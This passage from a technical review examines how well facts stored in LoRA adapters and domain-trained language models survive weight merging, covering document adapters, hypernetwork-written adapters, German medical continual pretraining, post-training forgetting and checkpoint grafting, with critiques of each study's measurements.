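The merged adapters beat the text on all four tests, though with the much smaller Llama-3.2-1B they lost on two. This comparison provides little evidence about retention because it doesn't include the model's score with no documents or its score with only the right passage's adapter.

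The scoring also favours the adapters because F1 penalises long answers, as Tang, Ni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Understanding Parametric Knowledge Injection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. In their example, a correct but detailed answer produced with the text in the prompt scores 0.33, while a bare correct answer from the adapters scores 1. When they had another language model judge whether each response contained the right answer, merged adapters no longer consistently beat text in the prompt, although combining the two still did best. The judge agreed with human annotators on 96.7% of a sample of 300.

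An experiment by Su and colleagues also suggests that much of the benefit comes from the form of the answers. They started every adapter from weights trained on 600 questions and answers from the benchmarks' training sets, none of which were in the test. This raised Llama-3-8B's score on ComplexWebQuestions from 45.4 to 55.9, a slightly larger gain than the adapters had shown over putting the text in the prompt. These questions can teach a model how a benchmark phrases its answers, but they probably contain few of the facts in the test.

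Carraz Rakotonirina, Hardalov and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should a Document Live*, object to the choice of documents because the base model had presumably seen these Wikipedia passages in pretraining. An adapter may then only have to help the model recall a fact that its base weights already contain. The merges of single facts suggest that such facts survive merging much more easily, since those the base model nearly knew tended to survive best.

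### Reading a document and remembering it

The high scores for adapters and text together are hard to interpret, because the adapters might supply facts or might just make the model better at finding answers in the text it is given. In *Mostly Reading*, Pulici, Chu and colleagues (2026) found a way to separate these two effects. For each of 150 Wikipedia articles, they trained a rank-8 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the article and eight questions and answers about it, and kept four more questions for testing.

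In the open-book test, the model answers these questions with the article in the prompt. In the cloze test, it fills in the blank in a sentence that states one of the facts, without the article. None of the adapters had trained on such sentences, so having learned the format of the training questions doesn't help much.

Pulici and colleagues then merged collections of 2 to 32 adapters. They compared the merged adapters with a random adapter, trained on an article outside the collection, and with a single adapter trained on all the collection's articles together. The table shows how much of the gain from each article's own adapter these alternatives recovered for collections of 16 or more.

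| Adapter used | Open-book | Cloze |
|---|---|---|
| Random adapter | 82% | 2% |
| Merged adapters (three methods) | 87–89% | 12–16% |
| One adapter trained on all the articles | 99% | 94% |

An adapter trained on the wrong article helped almost as much as the right one when the article was in the prompt. Open-book scores therefore mostly measure a habit of extracting answers from a supplied text, which every adapter had learned. Similarly, an adapter trained on an article's questions without the article raised the open-book score from 0.50 to 0.77, close to the 0.82 of an adapter trained on both, but did worse than the base model on the cloze test.

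Merging preserved this habit but lost most of the facts. The cloze estimates are imprecise, with intervals that run from below zero to as much as 32%, but they are far below the 94% for joint training. The single adapter from joint training had the same rank as each of the others, so limited capacity doesn't explain the loss.

Normalized accuracy, which divides one raw score by another, would have hidden nearly all of this loss. The merged adapters' cloze scores were 80 to 87% as high as those of the articles' own adapters, but the base model's were 81% as high with no adapter.

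This comparison between a habit and a set of facts is closer than any of the earlier ones because the same adapters learned both and went through the same merges. It still doesn't show that facts are inherently fragile. All the adapters had learned to answer from a text, but only one had learned the facts in any given article. Averaging 16 adapters leaves a change found in only one of them at about 6% of its strength and a change shared by all of them at full strength, which roughly matches the table.

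The experiment's main weakness is that the adapters added little knowledge that merging could lose. An article's own adapter raised cloze recall by only 0.094 on a scale from 0 to 1, because the base model already knew most of the facts. Documents that the model doesn't know give a clearer test. The result was also sensitive to numerical precision. Pulici and colleagues first tested the adapters at a different precision from the one used in training, and correcting this lowered the measured gain by 0.045.

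### Documents the model had not seen

Carraz Rakotonirina and colleagues at Amazon ran this test with Qwen3-8B and five sets of documents: fictional patient records (LongHealth), stories and articles (QuALITY), research papers (QASPER), corporate earnings reports (FinQA) and IBM technical support notes (TechQA). A larger model wrote questions about each document, and Qwen3-8B answered them with the document in its prompt. They then trained an adapter for each document to reproduce those answers and their probabilities without the document in the prompt.

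The adapters worked well one at a time. Across the five sets, Qwen3-8B averaged 24.9 without any document, 64.5 with the right document's adapter and 73.6 with the document's text.

Adapters that each store a document worked badly when merged. When a search system chose the documents and their adapters were merged by plain averaging, the FinQA score fell from 34.5 with one retrieved document to 4.9 with three. On TechQA it fell from 57.4 to 23.5. With no document, the model scores 2.9 on FinQA and 21.1 on TechQA, so the three-way merges kept only about 6% and 7% of the gain from a single document. If anything, these figures understate the loss from merging, because the right document is more likely to be among three results than to be the top one.

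Averaging three adapters leaves each delta at 33% of its strength, but retention is only 6 or 7%, much lower than a proportional loss would give. The results for five retrieved passages help explain why. Passages often come from the same long document, whose adapter then enters the merge only once, so the number of adapters in a merge varies. Retention here is relative to the right document's adapter, and the last column shows the share of its strength that each delta keeps.

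| Test | No document | Right adapter | Merged | Average number of adapters | Retention | $1/n$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongHealth | 37.5 | 75.3 | 51.2 | 2.5 | 36% | 40% |
| QuALITY | 43.6 | 73.7 | 56.0 | 2.2 | 41% | 45% |
| FinQA | 2.9 | 49.0 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 5% | 20% |
| TechQA | 21.1 | 74.3 | 21.7 | 4.9 | 1% | 20% |

On LongHealth and QuALITY, retention is close to what proportional dilution would give. Both are multiple-choice tests, where a weakened memory can still be enough to pick the right option. FinQA and TechQA require the model to produce exact content with no options to choose from. A FinQA answer is a formula that must come within 1% of the correct value. If a question needs two figures from a report and the merge preserves each independently with a probability of 25%, the model will have both only about 6% of the time. Searches that miss the right document add to the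 loss, and interference may too, but part of the difference between the tests probably comes from how much each requires the model to remember.

The extra documents in these merges may be irrelevant to the question. A FinQA question is about one company's report, so the adapters for other reports don't help answer it. This makes the test hard for a system that picks adapters for each question, since it could use fewer. But the test is fair for permanent merging, where the model answering a question about one pump always includes the deltas for all the other pumps. Irrelevant text in the prompt did no comparable harm, as the scores for ordinary RAG held steady or improved when the search returned more documents.

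Joint training also did better than merging here, though not as well as it did on Wikipedia. A single adapter trained on every document in the set scored 13.0 on FinQA and 40.0 on TechQA, achieving 32% and 52% of the gain from one retrieved adapter. That adapter had to store 380 earnings reports for FinQA or 496 support notes for TechQA, while each merge combined only three single-document adapters.

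Larger adapters didn't help. With ten retrieved passages, FinQA scores were around 5 at every adapter size. The choice of merge operator also made little difference. With five passages, averaging, concatenation, TIES and DARE scored within about a point of one another on every test. Carraz Rakotonirina and colleagues conclude that the problem lies in combining independently trained adapters at all.

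That conclusion may be too strong. Unscaled concatenation would produce an update five times as large as averaging, so scores this similar suggest that the concatenated update had been rescaled, which would make it equivalent to averaging. DARE also leaves a delta's average strength unchanged. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about whether a larger merge coefficient would have recovered some of the facts. Pulici and colleagues did tune the coefficient and found no improvement over $1/n$, but they apparently used open-book scores, which hardly depend on the stored facts.

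Carraz Rakotonirina and colleagues also tested Cartridges, which store a document as a set of trained internal vectors that the model attends to as if it had just read a text. Several Cartridges can be used side by side without averaging. On LongHealth, the score with Cartridges rose from 70.8 with one retrieved passage to 83.2 with ten. The Cartridges had to be trained for combination, and they somewhat damaged the model's other abilities, especially coding. Still, the contrast with merged adapters suggests that facts get lost when documents have to share the same weights.

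### Merging only the right adapters

Back and colleagues excluded irrelevant documents by using TIES to merge exactly the adapters for the recent research papers that their questions came from. They varied the number of adapters from one to five, and the score was highest with one and fell with each one added. So poor search results weren't the only cause of the losses in the Amazon experiments. But each question still concerns only part of the merge, and the other papers' deltas can dilute or disturb that part even if other questions need them.

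They also showed that separate adapters store facts well as long as nobody merges them. Many small adapters stored more of a 64,000-token phone book than a single large adapter with the same total number of parameters, provided that the system always loaded the right one. On the research papers, choosing the adapter by text similarity instead of always using the right one lowered the score substantially, sometimes below that of a single adapter trained on all the papers.

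Merging the top three candidates can then protect against choosing the wrong adapter. Back and colleagues compared five merging methods. TIES performed best and about matched the single adapter. Plain averaging was a little less reliable, and concatenation scaled to the size of an average came close to it. DARE did worse, and unscaled concatenation collapsed. TIES beat the adapter with the highest similarity score, but this doesn't show that merging preserved the facts well, because a merge that keeps a third of the right document's facts is still better than an adapter for the wrong document, which has none of them.

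The most favourable results for merging are on QuALITY. Here Back and colleagues cut each text into chunks, trained an adapter per chunk, and compared the best-matching chunk's adapter, a TIES merge of the top three, and a single adapter with no splitting into chunks. The percentages of correct answers, without any text in the prompt, were as follows:

| Model | Base | Single adapter | Best chunk | Three chunks merged |
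|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 25.8 | 29.9 | 24.3 | 26.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.0 | 42.4 | 37.8 | 42.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 26.4 | 33.2 | 32.7 | 39.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.1 | 44.1 | 39.5 | 46.3 |

The merge equalled or beat the single adapter on three of the four models. QuALITY might suit merging because chunks of one story share characters and events, so their adapters have more in common than the adapters for two companies' accounts. A vague memory of the plot may also be enough to rule out wrong options.

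The base scores suggest, however, that much of the rise from 26.1% to 46.3% could come from learning how to answer the questions. Qwen3-8B's base score of 26.1% is close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options, but the same model scored 43.6% on QuALITY in the Amazon experiments without seeing any document. The prompts differed, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable. Every chunk's adapter might learn how to answer the questions, and averaging would preserve that.

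On NarrativeQA, which asks for free-form answers about books and film scripts, the merge of three adapters scored lower than the single adapter for all four models. With Qwen3-8B, the merge scored 21.2, the single adapter 25.8, and the base model 16.4. Back and colleagues attribute the merge's lower scores to errors in choosing and merging adapters, and to the difficulty of connecting events from different chunks.

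Merging three adapters and also putting the text in the prompt gave some of the study's highest scores. Qwen3-8B, for example, scored 76.3% on QuALITY this way, against 72.9% with the text alone. The open-book results on Wikipedia give reason to doubt that stored facts explain the difference.

### Mistakes in scale

The collapse of unscaled concatenation seems to conflict with Parametric RAG, which also adds three adapters at full strength. The likely reason is that its adapters were very small changes, trained at rank 2 for a single pass, and three small changes can be added at full strength without the damage that three large ones cause.

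Scale is also easy to get wrong. Pulici and colleagues first averaged LoRA's $A$ and $B$ matrices separately, the shortcut described in the first section, which left each adapter's own update at $1/N^2$ of its strength instead of $1/N$. Open-book scores fell smoothly as the collections grew, from 82% of what the documents' own adapters scored with four documents to 62% with 32, and the researchers at first attributed the decline to merging itself. It disappeared once they divided each matrix by $\sqrt{N}$ instead of $N$. The corrected method still includes the cross-terms between adapters, but they made little difference, as its open-book retention stayed within 0.035 of that of properly averaged updates.

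### Adapters written by a hypernetwork

Training an adapter for every document takes time. A hypernetwork, which is a neural network that outputs the weights of another network, avoids this. After training on many documents, it can produce an adapter for a new one in a single pass. The survey *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Natural Language Processing* (2024) describes a version of Parametric RAG that works this way, and another in which documents share a small set of adapters.

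Yang and colleagues compared such adapters with ordinary fine-tuned ones on the same 500 short passages. They used two hypernetworks, Doc-to-LoRA (with the language model Gemma-2-2B) and SHINE (with Qwen3-8B). They measured the cosine between the deltas for different passages, where 0 means two deltas are at right angles and 1 means they point the same way.

| How the adapter came about | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen3-8B |
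|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on the passage's text | 0.005 | 0.001 |
| Fine-tuned on questions and answers | 0.014 | 0.025 |
| Written by a hypernetwork | 0.144 | 0.888 |

The fine-tuned adapters are nearly orthogonal, so averaging them shrinks each one's contribution and the others don't make up for it. Pulici and colleagues also found that their Wikipedia adapters were nearly orthogonal, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0066.

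LoRA makes deltas look unrelated even when they aren't, so these small cosines don't prove that the adapters contain different things. Each adapter's $A$ matrix starts with random values, which largely determine the few input directions its delta can use. Pulici and colleagues calculate that two adapters with identical training signals but different random starts would have a cosine of about 0.0018. Their own adapters were also nearly orthogonal, but all had learned the same reading habit, and the merges preserved it. This fits the linear picture, in which averaging preserves a habit even if the adapters learned it through different weights.

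SHINE's cosine of 0.888 is at the opposite extreme. Suppose each delta has length 1 and is the sum of a shared part and a private part, where the private part is orthogonal to the shared part and to every other private part. The cosine between two deltas is then the squared length of the shared part, and the private part has length $\sqrt{1-0.888}$, or about 0.33. Most of each SHINE delta is therefore much the same for every passage, and the smaller private part holds whatever distinguishes one passage from another. Averaging the deltas keeps the shared part but dilutes the private parts.

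Yang and colleagues tried to get around this by merging at an earlier stage. A hypernetwork first represents a document as a list of numbers, called a latent, and then turns the latent into an adapter. Their Latent Merger averages the latents of several documents and adds a learned correction, and the hypernetwork turns the result into one adapter of the usual size. They trained the correction on other passages so that the merged adapter would give the same answers as each document's own adapter. Merging in the strict sense involves no training, so this method goes a step beyond it, but the correction doesn't need retraining for new documents.

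The table compares Latent Merger with averaging the finished deltas and compressing the average to the usual rank. The scores are F1 on questions about the passages, which the model doesn't see when it answers.

| Documents merged | Doc-to-LoRA, averaged deltas | Doc-to-LoRA, Latent Merger | SHINE, averaged deltas | SHINE, Latent Merger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no merge) | 66.8 | 66.8 | 56.8 | 56.8 |
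| 2 | 48.5 | 50.7 | 44.6 | 50.2 |
| 5 | 22.0 | 29.8 | 29.3 | 39.8 |
| 10 | 15.5 | 21.0 | 23.6 | 30.2 |

In a larger version of the test, Gemma-2-2B scored 10.6 without any adapter. If that is taken as the base score, Latent Merger kept about 71% of Doc-to-LoRA's gain with two documents, 34% with five and 19% with ten. With 50 documents, the most in the larger test, the score was 13.0, barely above the base.

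SHINE appears to retain more, about 49% at ten documents. With 50 documents it scored 21.5, against 5.0 for Qwen3-8B with no adapter. But that base score is suspiciously low, since Qwen3-8B is much larger than Gemma-2-2B and should know more. Qwen3-8B may have given longer answers, which F1 penalises. If the large part that SHINE's adapters share teaches the model to answer briefly, averaging any number of adapters would preserve that improvement. Testing an adapter for a random passage would show how much of the score comes from brevity, as it did for the Wikipedia articles.

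Adding the deltas at full strength failed badly, as expected given how much they overlap. SHINE's score fell to 12.2 with two documents and to zero with five. Doc-to-LoRA's score was 30.9 with two and 0.6 with ten.

The concatenation baseline for Doc-to-LoRA looks wrong. Concatenation scaled by $1/N$ is another form of averaging, so it should score about the same as the compressed average unless the compression matters a great deal. With SHINE and two documents, concatenation scored 44.3 and the compressed average scored 44.6. With Doc-to-LoRA, they scored 24.1 and 48.5. A difference in scaling could explain this, for example if the software divides an adapter by its rank and concatenation doubles the rank. Whatever the cause, Doc-to-LoRA's low concatenation scores are poor evidence about averaging.

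Yang and colleagues also tested 300 questions that each need two documents, with only the merged adapter as a source. Averaging the latents and using the merger trained on single-passage questions each gave 36.0% correct answers, while a merger trained partly on two-document questions reached 42.0%. The comparison includes no score for the base model, so it's unclear how much the adapters contributed. The questions also test whether a model can chain facts from separate adapters, which is different from whether it retains them.

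### Merging whole models trained on separate collections

The adapters discussed so far were small, and most stored one document. *MEMO* (Quek, Lee and colleagues, 2026) merged complete models trained on much more data. In its system, a memory model is trained on a collection of documents and is not given them again. To answer a user's question, a second language model, the executive, sends a series of simpler queries to the memory model and combines the outputs into an answer.

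To test whether the memory could grow by merging, they split ten books and film scripts from NarrativeQA into two groups. A generator model wrote about 640,000 questions and answers for each group. They fine-tuned all the weights of one copy of Qwen2.5-14B on each group, then merged the two copies. They compared this with training one copy on both groups together. Counting the training done as each group arrived, merging needed a third less computing time, and the saving would grow with every further group.

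They tried 14 merge settings and reported the best, which was TIES keeping the top 30% of each delta. Its scores, in percentages of correct answers, were much lower than those of joint training:

| Executive model | No memory | Merged | Trained together | Share of joint training's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 5.4 | 15.8 | 26.9 | 49% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 26.6 | 34.5 | 53.6 | 29% |

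Quek and colleagues compare the merge with joint training rather than with the two separate parents, so these shares don't quite measure retention. They also chose the best setting by its score on the test questions, which makes it look slightly better than it would on new questions.

The other settings suggest that dilution wasn't the only problem. Task arithmetic, which the paper describes as adding both deltas at full strength, scored 12.7% with Qwen as the executive, about 34% of joint training's gain. This method doesn't scale anything down, so the loss must come from interference. Interference probably matters more here than with small adapters because each copy was trained for three passes on hundreds of thousands of examples, with every weight free to change. SLERP, halfway between the two models, did worst at 7.9%, barely above having no memory. Differences between the other settings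 are harder to interpret. DARE with plain addition showed no obvious trend, scoring 15.5%, 9.8% and 13.7% when it kept 30%, 50% and 70% of the entries.

Quek and colleagues' claim that the merged model still outperforms every retrieval system they tested holds with Gemini as the executive, but not with Qwen. With Gemini, the best retrieval system scored 26.6%, below the merged model. With Qwen, the merged model scored 15.8%, well below two ordinary retrieval systems that scored 20.6% and 21.4%.

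## Merging models trained further on a specialist domain

Organisations that want a medical or legal language model usually adapt a finished general model by continual pretraining on specialist text, rather than train one from scratch. This improves the model in the new domain but often damages other abilities, such as arithmetic or following instructions. The usual remedy is to average the specialised model with the model it came from, or with a chat model from the same family. BioMistral, a 2024 collection of open medical models, was an early example. *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues, 2026) credits BioMistral with strong results and uses the same kind of merge to adapt eight models to German medicine.

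Facts should be more likely to survive a merge of domain models than a merge of document adapters. A merge of domain models usually has only two parents, so each delta keeps about half its strength. A domain's important facts also recur in many texts, so the model has many chances to learn them. But training on so much text can move the weights a long way, and averaging is only reliable between models whose weights are fairly close together.

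### Turning a delta down

Averaging a specialised model with its own starting point is the simplest merge there is. If $\theta_0$ is the starting model, $\tau$ the delta from the domain training and $t$ the specialised model's share of the average, then

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = (1-t)\,\theta_0 + t\,(\theta_0 + \tau) = \theta_0 + t\tau$$

Merging a domain-trained model with its starting model only scales down the weight changes from domain training, because the starting model has no delta of its own to interfere with them. Under the linear picture, any new facts the merged model loses are therefore lost to dilution.

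Averaging with a chat model is different. If the domain model and the chat model both came from the same base model, the result is $\theta_0 + t\tau_{\text{domain}} + (1-t)\tau_{\text{chat}}$, and the chat delta can interfere with new facts as well as diluting them. (The chat vector described earlier avoids the dilution by adding the chat delta at full strength.)

Dilution affects some new facts more than others. Suppose the pump company trains a model on its whole archive of manuals, service reports and emails. The relief pressure of its best-selling pump appears in thousands of documents, while that of a pump it stopped making decades ago appears in a few. In the starting model, the right answer for each pump trails by 2 points. Training lifts it by 5 points for the popular pump and 3 for the old one, so the specialised model gets both right. An equal average halves these lifts, leaving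 margins of +0.5 and −0.5, so the merged model gets only the popular pump right. The same happens for any $t$ between 0.4 and 0.67.

By the deletion test, the popular pump's pressure is closer to a skill than to a pure fact, because thousands of documents state the same number. Domain training therefore teaches some facts that ought to survive merging about as well as skills do, and others that are as exposed as anything in a document adapter. (If the archive mentions a fact only once, the specialised model may not learn it at all, and then merging has nothing to lose.)

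### Eight models trained on German medicine

Doll and colleagues further trained instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models, with between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters, for one pass over 7.3 million German medical documents from the web, about 9.5 billion tokens. They saved 18 checkpoints per model and used SLERP to merge each checkpoint with its starting model.

Doll and colleagues vary the specialised model's share of the merge by layer. In the attention layers it rises from 0 at the start of the network to 1 at the end, while in the feed-forward layers it falls from 1 to 0. Both average about one half. They meant the attention layers to retain domain knowledge and the feed-forward layers to preserve general reasoning. That is an odd choice given Kaplan and colleagues' finding that training the feed-forward layers teaches a model new facts far better than training the attention layers does.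 If the same is true here, new facts survived mainly through the early feed-forward layers, and anything that depended on the last feed-forward layers was lost.

The merge repaired most of the damage from training. The table shows Qwen3's accuracy on two German tests, GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation of a short text).

| Model | Maths: start | Maths: trained | Maths: merged | Continuations: start | Continuations: trained | Continuations: merged |
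|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 9.4 | 5.1 | 18.2 | 33.4 | 35.1 | 34.6 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 34.7 | 32.3 | 47.5 | 42.9 | 45.2 | 44.8 |
| Qwen3 4B | 71.2 | 57.9 | 72.2 | 51.4 | 55.2 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 78.8 | 72.0 | 76.2 | 58.6 | 61.4 | 61.3 |

Medical training lowered the 4B model's mathematics score by 13 points, and merging restored all of them. For the 8B model, merging restored about three fifths of the loss.

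On the continuation test, by contrast, training improved the models' scores, and the merged models kept 72%, 84%, 99% and 96% of the gain, from the smallest model to the largest. These figures are rough, since the gains are only 2 to 4 points and each score has a standard error of about half a point, but they are well above the 50% that a half-strength delta might suggest. The models presumably got better at German, which they already largely knew and could learn from every document in the collection.

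The results were similar for general knowledge. All eight merged models scored higher than both of their parents on the full German version of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, though they beat the better parent by only 0.2 to 1.3 points. Averaging evidently preserved the kind of knowledge that a broad exam tests.

The mathematics scores need more caution. Qwen2.5-7B rose from 48.0% to 62.8% after training on medical documents, and the merged Qwen3 1.7B beat both its parents by about 13 points. Medical text is unlikely to have taught either model arithmetic. More likely, training or merging changed how the models formatted their answers. An inconsistency in the paper's table also suggests that formatting affected the scores. The table gives 44.5% for the untrained Qwen2.5-3B, but the standard error and row average beside it both correspond to about 2.5%. If the model really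 scored 2.5%, it was probably failing to answer in the expected form.

### Sounding like a doctor before knowing more medicine

Doll and colleagues tested the merged models' medical knowledge with multiple-choice questions from the clinical knowledge, anatomy and college medicine parts of the German MMLU, and from a machine translation of MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. To compare written answers, they gave 216 medical prompts to each merged model and to its starting model, and had GPT-5-mini pick the better answer or declare a tie.

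The models' written answers improved sooner than their exam accuracy. The median model reached 90% of its eventual gain in preference after 1.7 billion tokens and 90% of its gain in exam accuracy after 3.5 billion. Preference reached that point first in five of the six models whose curves were clear enough to compare. With so few models, the difference is just short of the usual standard of significance (p = 0.06).

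Much of the early improvement seems to have been in style. GPT-5-mini's scores for the answers' helpfulness, clarity and engagement levelled off early, while its scores for factuality kept rising until the end of training. The models' mix of words, which can be measured without a judge, settled after about 1.9 billion tokens.

Nearly all the models ended up with better-liked answers. On a scale where 0.5 means no preference, scores typically levelled off at 0.61 to 0.70 for Qwen2.5 and 0.53 to 0.64 for Qwen3, although the largest Qwen3 model finished slightly below 0.5. Exam gains were less even. The smallest Qwen2.5 model ended slightly worse than it began, while Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3 0.6B gained the most relative to their starting scores. Those two were also the only ones to finish above their starting models on a German version of HealthBench, a test with scoring criteria written by doctors.

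Models may learn style sooner than knowledge, as they learned the question-and-answer format sooner in Kaplan and colleagues' work, so this result may not show that merging preserves style better. Merging could still have widened the gap. Suppose the right answer trails the model's preferred answer by 2 points. The specialised model gives the right answer once training has raised its relative score by 2 points, but a half-strength merge keeps only half of that increase, so training must raise it by 4. Style improves by degrees, so half of a change in style can show up straight away.

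Comparing each checkpoint before and after merging would show how much of the delay came from merging. Readers can calculate retention from Doll and colleagues' tables for the task of choosing how a German text continues, but not for the medical exams, because the paper plots accuracy before and after merging without reporting the numbers.

### When the average is worse than both parents

Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, found that averaging with the starting model can fail badly. They count forgetting question by question, on the grounds that knowing one US president doesn't make up for forgetting another. Their measure is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly before some change and wrongly after it, minus the share that guessing alone would produce. If the accuracies before and after are $a_{\text{pre}}$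 and $a_{\text{post}}$, and each question has $k$ options, guessing produces

$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1-a_{\text{pre}}}{k-1}\,(1-a_{\text{post}})$$

With four options and a fall in accuracy from 80% to 70%, the formula subtracts 2% of the questions. The paper's version of this example subtracts about 4%, which doesn't match its formula. The formula treats guesses before and after as independent. Two closely related models may well make similar guesses, in which case the formula subtracts too much and understates forgetting.

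Counting this way reveals losses that average scores hide. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B is a version of Qwen2.5-7B trained further on a very large collection of code. Its overall score on a broad set of tests, corrected for guessing, fell only from 60.4 to 57.6, but 7.6% of the questions went from right to wrong and 6.2% went from wrong to right. Some of this is noise, because the models sampled their answers. Harmon and colleagues suspect that training barely changed Intellect-2, a 32B model, yet 1.3% of the questions still changed in one direction and 1.4% in the other.

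Merging is supposed to repair the loss of knowledge caused by specialist training. Larger coding models lost a smaller share of their earlier knowledge, with the loss falling from about 13% at 3 billion parameters to 9% at 32 billion. The mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B did much worse, losing more than a quarter of its base model's knowledge in "liberal arts", a category that includes history, law and geography.

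To see whether it does, Harmon and colleagues averaged three further-trained 7B models with their starting models, giving the starting model either 20% or 80% of the weight. Two of the three, OpenThinker and OpenThinker3, came from the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and had trained on worked reasoning. These are their scores on MMLU, corrected for guessing:

| Model | Liberal arts | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
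| Starting model | 73.0 | 65.3 |
| OpenThinker | 59.2 | 72.1 |
| Merge, 80% OpenThinker | 66.6 | 63.1 |
| Merge, 20% OpenThinker | 73.3 | 70.1 |
| OpenThinker3 | 68.9 | 81.1 |
| Merge, 80% OpenThinker3 | 30.2 | 12.6 |
| Merge, 20% OpenThinker3 | 39.2 | 27.0 |

A light merge with OpenThinker, using one fifth of the delta, kept 71% of the gain in mathematics and undid the whole 14-point loss in liberal arts. Although the liberal arts average recovered, some individual answers changed. Compared with the starting model, 3.7% of the liberal arts questions went from right to wrong and 3.9% went from wrong to right.

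With OpenThinker3, both merges collapsed. The merged models repeated words and phrases and typically never reached a final answer, although both parents worked well. Dilution can't explain this, because the starting model has none of the delta and works well. Interference can't explain it either, because there was only one delta. The assumption of linearity must have failed, since interpolating between the parents' weights produced models worse than either parent. A fact that such a merge fails to produce may still be in its weights, but we can't tell from its answers.

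The third merge combined Qwen2.5-7B with its coding version, which makes it the closest of the three to the domain recipe. Harmon and colleagues report that mixing in even 20% of the base model made the coding model worse, and that merging didn't reduce forgetting. But the exact forgetting rates are hard to interpret because the comparison appears to be mislabeled. Its reference scores match those the paper gives elsewhere for the coding model and its instruction-tuned version, not those for the base model and the coding model.

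Whichever labels are right, the linear average with 80% of the weight on the starting model seriously damaged reasoning but did not, on average, reduce recall. The merged model scored 31.0 on logic, compared with 51.9 and 47.2 for the two reference models. On knowledge questions it scored 58.2, compared with 56.4 and 52.5. Both parents had probably learned most of those facts before their training diverged, so averaging couldn't weaken them.

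Harmon and colleagues offer two possible reasons why merging failed. The first is that they merged only two models at a time, whereas earlier work often merged eight or more. That seems unlikely to be the main reason, since Doll and colleagues also merged two models at a time and their merges generally worked.

The second is that their models had drifted too far apart. This fits the bound in Song and Zheng's survey, which gives a weaker guarantee as the parent models move apart. It also fits the contrast between OpenThinker, with a weight-drift ratio of 1.8%, and OpenThinker3, with 20%. But the coding model's ratio was 87%, and its merges held up far better than OpenThinker3's. Distance is probably a warning sign but not a reliable predictor. Doll and colleagues give no comparable measure for their models, so it's hard to say how close those models came to drifting too far apart.

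### What a domain exam can show

A merged medical model may keep its whole gain on a medical exam and still have lost many of the rarer facts it had learned, because exams mostly test what every doctor should know, and medical texts repeat that material often. In the pump example, an exam about best-selling pumps would show 100% retention.

The gain may come from existing knowledge becoming easier to reach in German, rather than from new facts. Qwen's pretraining data very likely included a good deal of English medical text before Doll and colleagues trained the model on German text. Correct answers that draw on this knowledge score only slightly below the top-scoring wrong ones in the starting model, so they should survive merging easily. Doll and colleagues also acknowledge that the original exam questions might have been in the pretraining data, and that translating them only partly removes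 this problem.

Labels such as "knowledge" can also cover tests of different abilities. In the 2025 preprint of their paper, Harmon and colleagues list the contents of their knowledge category as two sets of general knowledge questions from MMLU, a test of counting objects, and a test of understanding short stories. A merged model could therefore lose some facts and still keep the same score in this category by counting objects more accurately.

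Test scores also depend on how the questions are asked. When Harmon and colleagues used a chat-style prompt with the coding models, the models appeared to forget a great deal. A question about a US president, for example, might get a reply followed by program code, with the answer somewhere in it. Showing the models a few solved examples first removed much of the apparent forgetting. So if such a model's exam score recovers after it is merged with a chat model, the merge may have restored its ability to answer clearly without restoring any facts.

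A legal model shows how little of a domain score may depend on recall. Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Thomson*, describe a model for legal, tax and news work that Thomson Reuters built by training the open model Qwen3.5-397B further. Its average on ten legal tests rose from 73.3 to 78.4, and its average on general tests rose too, from 73.5 to 76.7. These scores compare the starting model with the finished one after every stage of training, including reinforcement learning, so they don't measure what a merge keeps. They do show where a gain in a domain can come from:

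| Test | Qwen3.5-397B | Thomson |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-step legal work (Harvey Legal Agent Benchmark) | 70.6 | 85.7 |
| Summarising legal documents | 82.5 | 90.0 |
| Legal reasoning | 66.5 | 73.2 |
| Understanding contracts | 68.4 | 71.0 |
| Questions about tax | 85.1 | 87.9 |
| General factuality | 76.2 | 73.7 |

The test of multi-step legal work accounts for almost 30% of the rise in the legal average. Summarising a document or interpreting a contract depends largely on the text given to the model, much like the open-book test in Pulici and colleagues' study. Scores on tax questions, which probably depend more on stored knowledge, rose by under 3 points, and general factuality fell. If Chen and colleagues merged Thomson with its starting model and the legal average held steady, that would mostly be evidence that merging preserves skills.

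Chen and colleagues' legal average, like the medical exams, mixes common and obscure points. Neither Doll and colleagues nor Harmon and colleagues sort their questions by how often the training text states the answer. Doll and colleagues, at least, could do so for their German medical models, because they know which 7.3 million documents the models were trained on and could count how many contain a given drug dose or side effect. They could then test the models before and after merging on facts that appear in thousands of documents and on facts that appear in only five or ten.

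## Adding one set of new facts to a finished model, and using merged facts with merged skills

Often there is only one set of new facts to add, as when a company wants a finished model, already trained to follow instructions and reason, to know the contents of a manual. Training the finished model directly on the manual tends to damage its other abilities. In 2026 two research groups tried an alternative that both call grafting. They trained an earlier version of the model on the new material and added the resulting delta to the finished version. The facts survived far better than in merges of several document adapters.

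### Learning the delta on an earlier checkpoint

A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved at some point in its training. Wu, Zhang and Raghunathan (2026), in *Off-Policy Merging Beats On-Policy Self-Distillation for Continual Learning*, fine-tune an early checkpoint $\theta_{\text{early}}$ on the new data to get $\theta'_{\text{early}}$, and then compute

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_{\text{finished}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{M}_\rho\big(\theta'_{\text{early}} - \theta_{\text{early}}\big)$$

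where $\lambda$ is the merge coefficient and $\mathcal{M}_\rho$ is an optional mask, which removes the fraction $\rho$ of the delta that is most likely to disturb the finished model.

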